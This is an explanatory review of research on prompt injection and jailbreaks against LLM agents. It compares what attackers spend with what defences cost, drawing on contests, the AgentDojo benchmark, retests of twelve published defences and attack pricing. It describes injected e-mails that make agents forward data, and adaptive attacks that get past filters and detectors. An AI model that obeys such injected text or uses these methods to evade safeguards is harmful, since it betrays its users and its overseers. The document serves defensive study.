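# Attacker Effort and Defender Burden in Securing AI-Enabled Systems

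## What an attacker spends and what a defender spends

An AI-enabled system is a product whose behaviour depends on a machine-learning model. In most current products that is a large language model, which produces text by continuing the text it receives, and ordinary software around it supplies a chat window, a search function or access to someone's files. Securing such a system means keeping it from doing what its developer or user does not want, even when someone is trying to make it do so. Attacker effort is the time, skill, queries and money that go into a successful attack. Defender burden is the computation, engineering and human review that protection requires, plus the harmless requests that a filter blocks by mistake and the useful work that a product no longer does because of its safeguards.

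An AI assistant might read a person's e-mail and send messages in that person's name. The language model inside it outputs only text, and a second program, the wrapper, acts on some of that text. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) describes how this works. The wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of tools with descriptions. If the request needs a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is specially structured text that names the tool. The wrapper detects the call, runs the tool and returns the result to the model without notifying the user. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. A language model that pursues a task in this way is called an agent. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the agent calls a tool that fetches the messages, and the messages become part of the model's input.

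Two kinds of people might attack this assistant. One is its own user, who wants something the developer meant it to refuse, such as a convincing phishing message, and rewords the request until the model complies. Input that achieves this is a jailbreak. Jailbreaks can be simple; Rescorla cites work in which rewriting a prohibited request as verse was enough to jailbreak a variety of models. The other attacker has no access to the assistant and sends its user an e-mail containing instructions for the model, perhaps to forward confidential messages to an outside address. This is a prompt injection, and the user is its victim. Prompt injections arrive in untrusted text, meaning any content reaching the model that someone other than the user or the developer could have written. For an e-mail assistant, that is nearly the whole inbox. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) notes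 that Microsoft has already had to register an information-disclosure vulnerability of this kind in its M365 Copilot assistant.

### One stream of text

Both attacks exploit two properties of language models. The more familiar one is that the same input can produce different answers. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The surrounding software usually draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so one unlikely draw near the beginning can lead to a compliant answer instead of a refusal. Rescorla adds that training is imperfect, so an input very similar to the training examples may still produce behaviour that nobody predicted. A tester therefore learns little from a single refusal, and an attacker whose message has failed may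 have good reason to send it again.

The other property is the lack of a firm boundary between instructions and data. The user's request and the stranger's e-mail reach the model as one sequence. In SQL injection, an older attack, somebody types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the typed text so that the database can never interpret the text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models offer no place to apply such a fix, because inside them "there is only ever 'next token'".

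Developers put markers between trusted and untrusted text, but the markers are also text. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why they give no guarantee of protection. The model processes everything as a single sequence, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text and draw the model's attention (the weight it gives to each part of its input) away from the developer's instructions. Other defenses train the model to rank some instructions above others, or scan incoming text for suspicious content. David C regards all of these defenses as attempts to add a distinction that the technology does not have.

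He recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that an outsider may always be able to misdirect, and limiting what a misdirected model can do. He endorses a rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. A stranger cannot send mail from the user's account, so an assistant should not be able to either while it is reading a stranger's mail. This would stop the forwarding attack outright, but it would also make the assistant much less useful, since replying to strangers is a large part of dealing with e-mail. The rule also does not help when the harm is in the model's answer itself. In Rescorla's example, hidden text in a scientific paper tells a reviewing model to praise the paper, and restricting the model's tools would not prevent a dishonest review.

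### The arithmetic of repetition

If complete prevention is out of reach, what matters is how often an attack works and how many times the attacker can try. Let p be the probability that one attempt succeeds, and suppose that attempts are independent and p stays the same. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A defence that stops 99 attempts in 100 has a 63% chance of failing at least once against an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts (p = 1%, k = 100).

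| Success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

An attack success rate, the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches the goal, therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed. The formula is only a first approximation, and real success rates can be higher or lower than it predicts.

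One reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of success on half of an attacker's targets and no chance on the other half. The average rate is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each target, the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of them. That share stays below 50% however many attempts the attacker makes, while the formula gives nearly 100% after enough attempts. Whenever success rates vary between targets, using their average in the formula overstates how often repeated attempts succeed, because the easy targets are compromised early and the later attempts go to the hard ones.

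*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the shape of the resulting curve. On any single problem, the probability of continued failure falls exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula implies. But a collection can contain many problems with very small success rates, and the average failure rate across it then follows a power law, which declines much more slowly. Researchers first saw this pattern in models solving mathematics and coding problems, and the paper notes that it also appears in repeated jailbreak attempts.

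VentureBeat reported prompt injection results from the system card (the developer's own test report) that Anthropic released in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, prompt injection succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have reached that level by the eighth. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, so the surface under attack evidently matters at least as much as the number of attempts.

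Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who sees why an attempt failed can change the next one, so p rises as the attempts go on. A public contest organised by Abdelnabi and colleagues, which used a simulated e-mail assistant much like the one above, gives some idea of this. To succeed, an entrant's e-mail had to reach the model's input, get past any defence, and cause the assistant to send a specified message to a specified address. Over two phases, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. They knew how the defences worked, were told which stages each submission had passed, and faced no penalty for failure.

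Fewer than 1% of the first phase's submissions succeeded from end to end. The defences look weaker when success is counted by team, as the organisers also did. In one setting, the assistant also had to include a confidential figure from another e-mail in its message. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the model in that setting, 60% of the teams that tried to get past a text classifier (a model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or forbidden) eventually did so. The share was 32% against a second language model acting as judge and 17% against all the defences at once.

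Across all the contest's settings, successful teams averaged 89 failed submissions before succeeding against the classifier and 506 before succeeding against the judge. These averages leave out every team that gave up, so they understate the effort an attacker should expect. The number of failures also varied greatly. If attempts were independent and had a constant success probability p, the standard deviation of the number of failures would be about equal to the mean. Abdelnabi and colleagues report 89 ± 426 for the classifier. If 426 is a standard deviation, it is nearly five times what this simple model predicts, as one would expect when teams and settings differ widely.

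For the second phase the organisers strengthened the defences, and the attacks changed in response. The original classifier caught 60% of the first phase's working attacks, meaning those that triggered the e-mail tool, but only 42% of the second phase's. Some of the drop came from the organisers' new blocklist, which rejected close variants of earlier attacks and so forced entrants to try unfamiliar ones. Still, roughly the same thing happens to a deployed filter. An adaptive attack is one that somebody revises in light of a particular defence, whereas a static attack comes from a fixed list drawn up without regard to the defence. The formula describes an attacker who keeps trying without learning from earlier attempts, so it sets no upper limit for an adaptive attacker.

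### What the defender has to show, and to pay for

An attacker needs only one success, while a defender needs many trials to show that successes are rare. For example, a developer who wants 95% confidence that a particular attack works less than once in a thousand attempts needs about 3,000 trials without a success. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the probability of seeing no successes in n trials would be 0.999^n, which first falls below 5% at n = 2,995. If the attack succeeds once during testing, the developer needs about 4,700 trials in total, with no further successes.

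Even then, the result only excludes success rates above 0.1%, and at a rate of 0.1% an attacker has an even chance of at least one success in 693 attempts. The trials also cover only one attack on one version of the system, so a new model, a revised prompt, an additional tool or a reworded attack requires new trials. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, an undefended agent used roughly 5,000 tokens of input and output per run. For each attack and configuration, 3,000 runs of that size would use about 15 million tokens.

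Filtering imposes a different burden, which depends mostly on the volume of harmless traffic. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless requests and receives a million of them along with 100 attacks. It will block 5,000 harmless requests, and even if it also catches every attack, 98% of what it blocks will be harmless. The number of these false positives would be the same if there were no attacks. Abdelnabi and colleagues set their classifiers to keep the false-positive rate below 5%, which at this volume would allow up to 50,000 wrongly blocked requests. Confirming that the rate is low also takes large samples. If a filter passes 300 harmless messages without an error, its false-positive rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

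An accurate e-mail filter is hard to build because ordinary messages are full of instructions. Colleagues ask one another to send things, and a good attack reads like another such request. The contest's two text classifiers caught between 60% and 68% of replayed first-phase attacks, at a threshold that produced no false positives on the organisers' harmless synthetic e-mails. The language-model judge caught 99.4%, also with no false positives on those e-mails. But such a judge requires an extra language-model call for every message, including the overwhelming majority that nobody tampered with.

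Wang and colleagues surveyed 41 papers on prompt-injection defences and found that 33 of the 41 add computation. Eighteen of those call another language model and five use a smaller trained one; most of the rest either retrain the main model or examine its internal activity. Of all 41, 22 can be added alongside an existing agent, while seven require a large-scale redesign of it. Ten need people to write security policies in advance or approve particular steps, which takes attention as well as time.

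In their survey, Wang and colleagues judge that 34 of the 41 defences cannot handle what they call context-dependent tasks, in which the agent must find out along the way what to do next. For example, a user who says "follow the setup instructions in this file" wants the agent to obey the file. A defence that accepts instructions only from the user's own message will make the agent fail this task. This loss of usefulness is usually measured by utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the system still completes with the defence switched on.

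They also tested several defences on GPT-4o-mini, which was already a small model at the time, so the proportions are more informative than the absolute figures. Task Shield, which uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's task, took 3.1 times as long as the undefended agent. Melon took 1.9 times as long and used twice as many input tokens. Simple measures, such as placing delimiters around untrusted text, added almost no overhead but gave little protection. Progent, which enforces rules on tool use, ran about a fifth faster than the undefended agent because it refused early. Its utility fell below 0.3, so latency alone would overstate its value.

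Defences differ in when they use resources. A training-time measure changes the model before release, for instance by rewarding it for ignoring instructions inside retrieved documents. This training adds little or no overhead to later requests, but the developer must train the model again to correct a weakness. A runtime measure acts while the system is in use, by filtering an input, marking untrusted text, checking a proposed tool call or asking a person for approval. It adds overhead to every request, but an operator can change it within hours and can apply it to a model that somebody else trained. All but four of the defences in the survey are at least partly runtime measures.

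The two are complements, and the contest data are some reason not to rely on training alone. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, had an attack success rate below 5% on earlier benchmarks. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed their contest's attacks against it, the rate was 32%. More recent models did better on a similar test. Of 500 new attacks generated from the contest's successful techniques, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2. However, nobody refined those attacks after they failed, so the figures show how well old techniques carry over but not what a patient attacker could achieve.

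The literature seldom provides enough data to calculate the ratio of defender burden to attacker effort. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) examined 92 papers that propose or evaluate a defence for agents. Only 18 (19.6%) report security, utility, token use and latency together. Another 36 (39.1%) discuss the defence's burden only in qualitative or theoretical terms, and the rest measure either utility or computation. Papers on threats report attacker effort even less often, with 14 of 86 giving the tokens or time an attack takes. Researchers have since put prices on repeated attempts against some agents, and they dispute whether published tests exaggerate the attacker's advantage, but for most published defences nobody can say what either side would spend.

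### AgentDojo

Comparison also requires a common test, but most tests are not shared between papers. Shahriar and colleagues counted 124 benchmarks and datasets in the threat papers, 93 of which appear in only one paper. AgentDojo is one of the few that are specific to agent security and in wider use. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built it to measure prompt injection against agents with tools.

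AgentDojo simulates four workplaces with 74 tools in total: an office suite with e-mail and calendar, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file, and 27 injection tasks, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every injection task in the same workplace gives 629 security cases. In each case, the attack text is somewhere that an outsider could plausibly have put it and that the agent will have to look, such as the body of an e-mail. Later versions are larger, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations.

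The benchmark measures three things. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which the agent completes the user's task without any harmful side effect. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code computes all three by checking the state of the simulated world afterwards, for instance whether money has been transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language-model judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They also allow several attacks to be scored as a set, which counts as successful if any attack in it succeeds. This approximates an attacker who picks the best attack for each case.

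The original AgentDojo scores are out of date. In 2024, models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in fewer than 25% of cases. By 2025, attacks on benchmarks of this type succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5 at most 0.2% of the time, according to results that Abdelnabi and colleagues cite, but the contest attacks they replayed themselves succeeded against it 23% of the time. The tasks differ, so the comparison is loose. But anyone can train or tune a defence against the benchmark's stock attacks, which are templates, so a low attack success rate is weak evidence of how a system would fare against an adaptive attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues anticipated this and designed AgentDojo as a framework to which researchers would add new attacks aimed at each new defence. Its results therefore depend heavily on which attacks the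 testers ran.

Wang and colleagues raise a separate objection about utility. In AgentDojo, the user's message normally determines what the agent should do, and nothing the agent reads during the task needs to change the plan. A defence can therefore ignore every instruction in untrusted text without lowering its score, but it would fail a user who asked the agent to follow instructions in a file. The newer benchmark AgentDyn includes helpful third-party instructions for this reason, along with longer tasks. *StepGuard* (2026), which trains a model to check an agent's steps, reports results on both benchmarks.

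## Twelve published defences tested against attackers who adapt

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, often with attacks that others wrote for different systems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The developers of most of the twelve had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The paper came out in October 2025 and later appeared at USENIX Security. Nasr and colleagues work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among other places, so the criticism came partly from companies that need such defences to work.

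The study considered three levels of attacker access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's parameters and can calculate how changing the input would affect the output. At the next level, the attacker can only send inputs and see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final text.

The attacks came from four families: gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, search guided by a language model, and human red-teaming, in which people with permission attack a system to find its weaknesses. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues picked the families they expected to work best and generally used the same kind of test as the defence's developers. The resulting rates therefore cannot be used to rank the defences. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand, since an automated attacker sometimes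 raises its score without achieving the attack's goal.

The search attack ran on 80 AgentDojo scenarios and could query the defended system up to 800 times in each. The human attackers were more than 500 entrants in a contest with $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges, also based on AgentDojo. Entrants could see the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but they did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

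### How each kind of defence fared

Prompting defences change only the text the model receives, so they are the easiest to install. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, in case that text has diverted the model from the request. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. Contest entrants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. A third prompting defence, RPO, targets jailbreaks by adding a passage that an optimiser has tuned against known attacks. Reinforcement learning defeated it 98% of the time and gradient-based optimisation 96%.

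The 1% figure overstates how well Spotlighting worked, because it comes from a test on Meta SecAlign, an injection-resistant model on which the static attacks succeeded only 5% of the time even without Spotlighting. On Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static attacks' success rate from 30% to 28%.

Meta SecAlign is one of three defences among the twelve that train the model on examples of attacks in the hope that it will also resist unfamiliar ones. Its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attack reached 96%. Attacks using reinforcement learning succeeded every time against the other two, Circuit Breakers (for jailbreaks) and StruQ (for prompt injection), although on StruQ the attacker only had to make the model output a chosen phrase. Nasr and colleagues conclude that training on a fixed set of attacks does not generalise, but not that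 training is useless, and some later models resist the same search attack.

Four of the defences are filters. Three of them, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector, are small language models fine-tuned to tell harmless text from known attacks. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google service. When the filters protected Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% of the time against each of the others. The attacker could see the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. Many of the successful attacks read like ordinary office messages.

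The last two defences rely on information the attacker is assumed not to know. Data Sentinel passes incoming text to a separate detector model along with a secret key and an instruction to repeat the key. If the detector fails to repeat the key, the text has presumably diverted it from its task. To succeed, an attack had to get past this check and switch the main model to a different task, for instance from judging a message's sentiment to detecting spam. The attack got past the check in every case, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model.

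Melon runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, the untrusted text must have caused them. On Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about Melon and 95% when the attacker knew its design. Keeping the design secret therefore lowered the success rate by about 19 percentage points, a benefit that would last only until someone published the design.

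### The model behind the defence

The rate above 90% depends on the model as well as the defence. Nasr and colleagues ran the search attack on several models and got very different results for two of them. The table gives utility only for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its query counts are medians over the scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | Static attack | Search attack | Median queries | GPT-5 Mini: search attack | Median queries |
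|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 |
| Melon | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 |

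On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, the search attack's success rate stayed below 90%. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise it to 90%, but they did not test this. The static attack, which the table omits for GPT-5 Mini, never succeeded on that model, even with no defence. A developer who tested Spotlighting on GPT-5 Mini with static attacks would have seen every attack fail, but the attacks would have failed without Spotlighting too.

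Nasr and colleagues write that the prompting defences made systems no more robust. That fits three of the four models they tested, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. With 80 scenarios, a 28-point gap is too large to be sampling error alone, but the search varies a good deal from run to run, and nobody has reported repeated runs for this comparison. A weak defence may add almost nothing unless the model is already fairly resistant.

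Changing the model also improved security more than most of the defences did. Attacks succeeded less often against undefended GPT-5 Mini than against Gemini 2.5 Pro with any defence except PIGuard. The median successful attack on undefended GPT-5 Mini also took more queries than on Gemini with any of the seven defences. GPT-5 Mini completed 72% of ordinary tasks without a defence, while Gemini with PIGuard completed 39%.

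### Image classifiers

Defences for image classifiers had already failed in much the same way. An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got past all ten methods they examined for detecting such images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences from a leading conference. Seven worked by disrupting the gradients that an attacker follows to find a damaging alteration, which made standard attacks fail without making the classifier much more robust. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. By 2020 nearly all new defences came with adaptive tests, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*,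 still broke all thirteen that they selected. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier paper without redesigning it for their own defence.

Nicholas Carlini is an author of all three papers and of the 2025 study, so this history comes largely from a few people, but it is well supported. Tramèr and colleagues sent their results to the developers of all thirteen defences. Twelve teams agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Adversarial training, which generates new attacks throughout training and teaches the classifier to withstand them, did hold up in 2018. One such classifier kept 47% accuracy on small pictures that attackers had slightly altered, while most of the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke fell to single digits. That is a real gain, but the best defence of the time still got about half of the altered pictures wrong.

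Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that language models make the problem even harder. Researchers working with images could limit the attacker to tiny changes and count the mislabelled pictures, but a chatbot's attacker can write anything, and people disagree about which answers count as harmful. Good attacks are also harder to find automatically, because text is made of discrete tokens that cannot be adjusted by tiny amounts as pixels can. On images, simple algorithms easily outperformed people. In each of the 29 scenarios that both the contest entrants and the search attack of Nasr and colleagues attempted, at least one entrant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, since up to several hundred people tried each scenario and the search had one run. Of the three individuals who attempted all 29, one did better than the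 search, at 75%, and two did worse.

### Breaking a defence and pricing it

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources, and say their aim is "not to study how hard it is to break any particular defense". In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day isn't secure in the sense that encryption is. This is a reasonable standard for testing a claim of near-zero attack success, but it doesn't measure how much effort a defence adds for the attacker. A defence that multiplies that effort by a hundred may be well worth having even if attackers can always break it eventually.

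The results include some evidence of how much effort the attacks required, and most of it suggests that they required little. The median successful search took between 13 and 110 queries, depending on the model and defence, and most searches stopped making progress after 100 to 200. For these attacks, at least, the assumption that attackers have large resources seems to matter less than one might expect. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two prompting defences raised the median by one query, and PIGuard raised it from 13 to 46. These medians exclude scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the effect of the stronger defences.

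Melon's results in the contest were different. On one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without Melon and 0.4% succeeded with it. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 9 to succeed without Melon and 250 with it. But the contest's rates are erratic. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it, though the filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. Entrants earned more for shorter attacks, so they had reason to keep resubmitting variants of one that already worked, which inflates the rate wherever someone succeeded early. The prize money was $500 per challenge, but nobody recorded how many hours the entrants spent.

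Later work with other attacks also suggests that attackers need little effort. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing prompt injection, includes an automated attack that needed on average 1.04 rounds per sample against PromptGuard, 1.87 against PIGuard and 1.93 against Data Sentinel, and took roughly eight seconds per sample. Those tests used question answering, where an attacker faces fewer obstacles than in a task with tools. A newer version of SecAlign took 4.6 rounds and also stopped more of the attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks beat static ones against every type of defence it covers, so the basic finding does not depend on one team's methods.

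Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, respond directly to the 2025 study. They think the underlying fault in robustness tests is treating every query as if it took the same amount of computation. Older branches of computer security use a system's work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it, and Ehghaghi and colleagues measure something similar for jailbreaks. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a gradient-based attack needed about 400 trillion arithmetic operations per prompt to reach a 50% success rate. Ready-made templates needed about 23 trillion, which a single data-centre GPU can perform in roughly a second. The gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation on this model as on a version one-fourteenth the size, while the templates needed only 2.8 times as much.

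They argue that a defender should aim to raise the minimum effort an attack requires until it deters realistic attackers. Their own figures show why this is difficult. An attacker will use the easiest method that works, so making the gradient-based attack take 20 times as much effort protects nobody while the templates still succeed. The models they tested were also small, and counting operations leaves out the attacker's skill and time, and the risk of losing an account.

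### Whether research conditions exaggerate the gap

Some researchers think the field's methods make attackers look stronger than they are. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues complain that attack papers assume unlimited free queries to a standalone model, while reviewers expect a defence to be nearly perfect. One of their examples is a published attack on software that flags improper access to hospital records, in which the attacker is a doctor or nurse with access to the detection model's internal details. Eykholt and colleagues point out that anyone with that access is already a serious insider threat and could probably bypass the model altogether.

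Eykholt and colleagues also ran an experiment on an image classifier, in which two standard attacks each succeeded in all 100 trials. They then added a monitor that raised an alarm when recent queries were too similar. On a classifier with adversarial training, the attacks then succeeded before detection in only 7 and 13 trials. An attacker can still get through by hiding the suspicious queries among enough harmless ones, but this takes longer and costs more. Most published attacks are not designed to avoid detection, because the usual test does not penalise conspicuous attacks.

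Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, makes the related complaint that attack papers are held to a lower standard of evidence than defence papers. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, whereas a defence has to work across many models and attacks without making the system much less useful. Zhang also counted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences. The count is weaker evidence than the argument because it depends heavily on the choice of reviews. One cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers, while another cites 19 and 162. And if attacks are simply easier to produce, a surplus of attack papers would reflect that real difference in difficulty rather than exaggerate it.

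The usual reply is that security depends on the strongest attacker. Athalye and colleagues argue that one working attack refutes a defence, while its developer has to show that no attack works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) accordingly describes tests against non-adaptive attacks as necessary but of "very limited utility". Eykholt and colleagues reject this reasoning because nobody can prove a claim about all possible attacks without a realistic limit on what the attacker can do. They have a point, but developers can address it by stating the limit. For example, a developer could claim that a filter makes attacks take ten times as much effort for someone who cannot see its scores, and others could test that. The developers of most of the twelve defences had instead reported that almost no attacks succeeded, and an adaptive attack is a fair test of that claim.

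How far the complaint applies to the 2025 study depends on the kind of attack. Someone attempting a jailbreak has to query the provider's own system, where a monitor can detect a hundred similar failures and suspend the account. A stranger sending a malicious e-mail would not see the assistant's response or a filter's confidence score, both of which the search attack received. But three of the four filters are public, and anyone can open an account with a commercial assistant, so the stranger can test e-mails in private and send the victim only the version that worked. Monitoring the victim's account would not reveal those tests.

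The search could tailor its attack to the user's request, which is fixed in each AgentDojo scenario. This advantage is harder to reproduce outside the study, because a real attacker has to guess what the user will ask and what else the assistant will be reading. The study does not measure how often the attacks would still succeed after a wrong guess. It also leaves out defences that fix the agent's plan in code before the agent reads any untrusted text, because most of the attacks would have been bound to fail against them.

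Eykholt and colleagues reviewed four documented attacks on deployed systems, most of them by security researchers. In all four, the attacker could query the model without limit, either through the service or on a private copy. The reviewers blame defenders for neglecting ordinary precautions, which is fair, but that neglect also made unlimited queries a realistic assumption for those systems.

The strongest available attacker also changes over time. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that adaptive attacks could not be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tested whether AI agents could break defences for image classifiers. The best agent broke 75% of the defences when their code had been simplified, but only 13% in the original research code. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used groups of cooperating agents to attack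 current models that had no filters around them. An attack counted as successful if the target model made a particular tool call unrelated to the user's request. Most of these calls were harmless, so a model that made them might still have refused a dangerous one.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model. It withstood 150 queries in all 100 scenarios when three weaker Gemini models attacked it. When the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon itself, it withstood 150 queries in 87 scenarios and the full budget of up to 320 in 66. The choice of attacker mattered even more for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which withstood 150 queries in at least 70 scenarios against each of the weaker attackers and in 31 against Gemini 4 Argon.

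Kurakin and colleagues also ran a version of their attack on the 80 AgentDojo scenarios from the 2025 study, against Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's additional protections switched on. It succeeded in 6 of them within 25 queries. In 2025, the search attack succeeded in half of the same scenarios within about 13 queries against an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attackers were different, and the later one was not the strongest available, but the effort needed for a successful attack on these scenarios appears to have risen considerably in a year.

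## The price of repeated attempts against tool-using agents

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) within the US standards agency NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It reports the results of attacking an agent that ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to the attacks in AgentDojo. Writing new attacks for this model raised the attack success rate, and so did trying each attack 25 times.

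In a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute, testers developed the new attacks on some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and measured them on other office tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for AgentDojo's strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in the other three simulated workplaces. The search attack of Nasr and colleagues could tailor its text to each request, so it was unclear whether attacks would work without that knowledge. These results show that an attacker did not need to know exactly what the user would ask this model. But the model is old, and untailored attacks may do worse against its successors.

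CAISI tested repeated attempts on five injection tasks. They ranged from sending a harmless e-mail to a stranger, through running a malicious program, to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% with one attempt and 80% with 25. The 81% above comes from a different set of tasks, so the two results are not part of the same series.

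If the odds had been equal on every task, the rate would have passed 80% on the second attempt, so the tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty. CAISI also distrusts the average because the tasks differ in how much harm they do. The malicious program ran often and could open the way to many other attacks. Stealing the files seldom worked but would be far more damaging than a stray e-mail.

CAISI staff spent several days repairing AgentDojo and adding injection tasks, and published the extended version as NIST's *AgentDojo-Inspect*. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a later contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model, but success rates varied widely, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. Neither exercise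 measured the cost of an attack.

### What 800 attempts cost

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the search attack from the 2025 study of twelve defences and ran it on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios, with up to 800 attempts in each. Each attempt tested one candidate text on the agent, which had to work through the whole task every time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and revised the candidates.

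The main target was Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues attacked it as released, with Meta-SecAlign training, and with their own method, SecPO. All three versions used Prompt Sandwiching, a weak defense, so even the "undefended" model had some protection. The attempt counts and costs below cover only scenarios in which the attack succeeded.

| Target | Success within 800 attempts | Median attempts | Median cost | Mean cost |
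|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, undefended | 81.3% | 13 | $0.43 | $0.88 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign | 78.8% | 53 | $2.56 | $5.92 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, SecPO | 8.8% | 96 | $13.20 | $34.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.3% | 29 | $1.44 | $8.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 29 | $0.91 | $2.68 |

Meta-SecAlign cut the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks from 26.9% to 2.2%, but it barely reduced the success of the search attack, which broke 63 of the 80 scenarios with the defense and 65 without it. With the defense, the median successful search attack took four times as many attempts and cost six times as much. At $2.56, the added effort is still unlikely to deter anyone who expects to gain more than a few dollars.

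A separate team at Pennsylvania State University also found that leading defences, including Meta-SecAlign, remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks (Yin, Geng and colleagues, *PISmith*, 2026).

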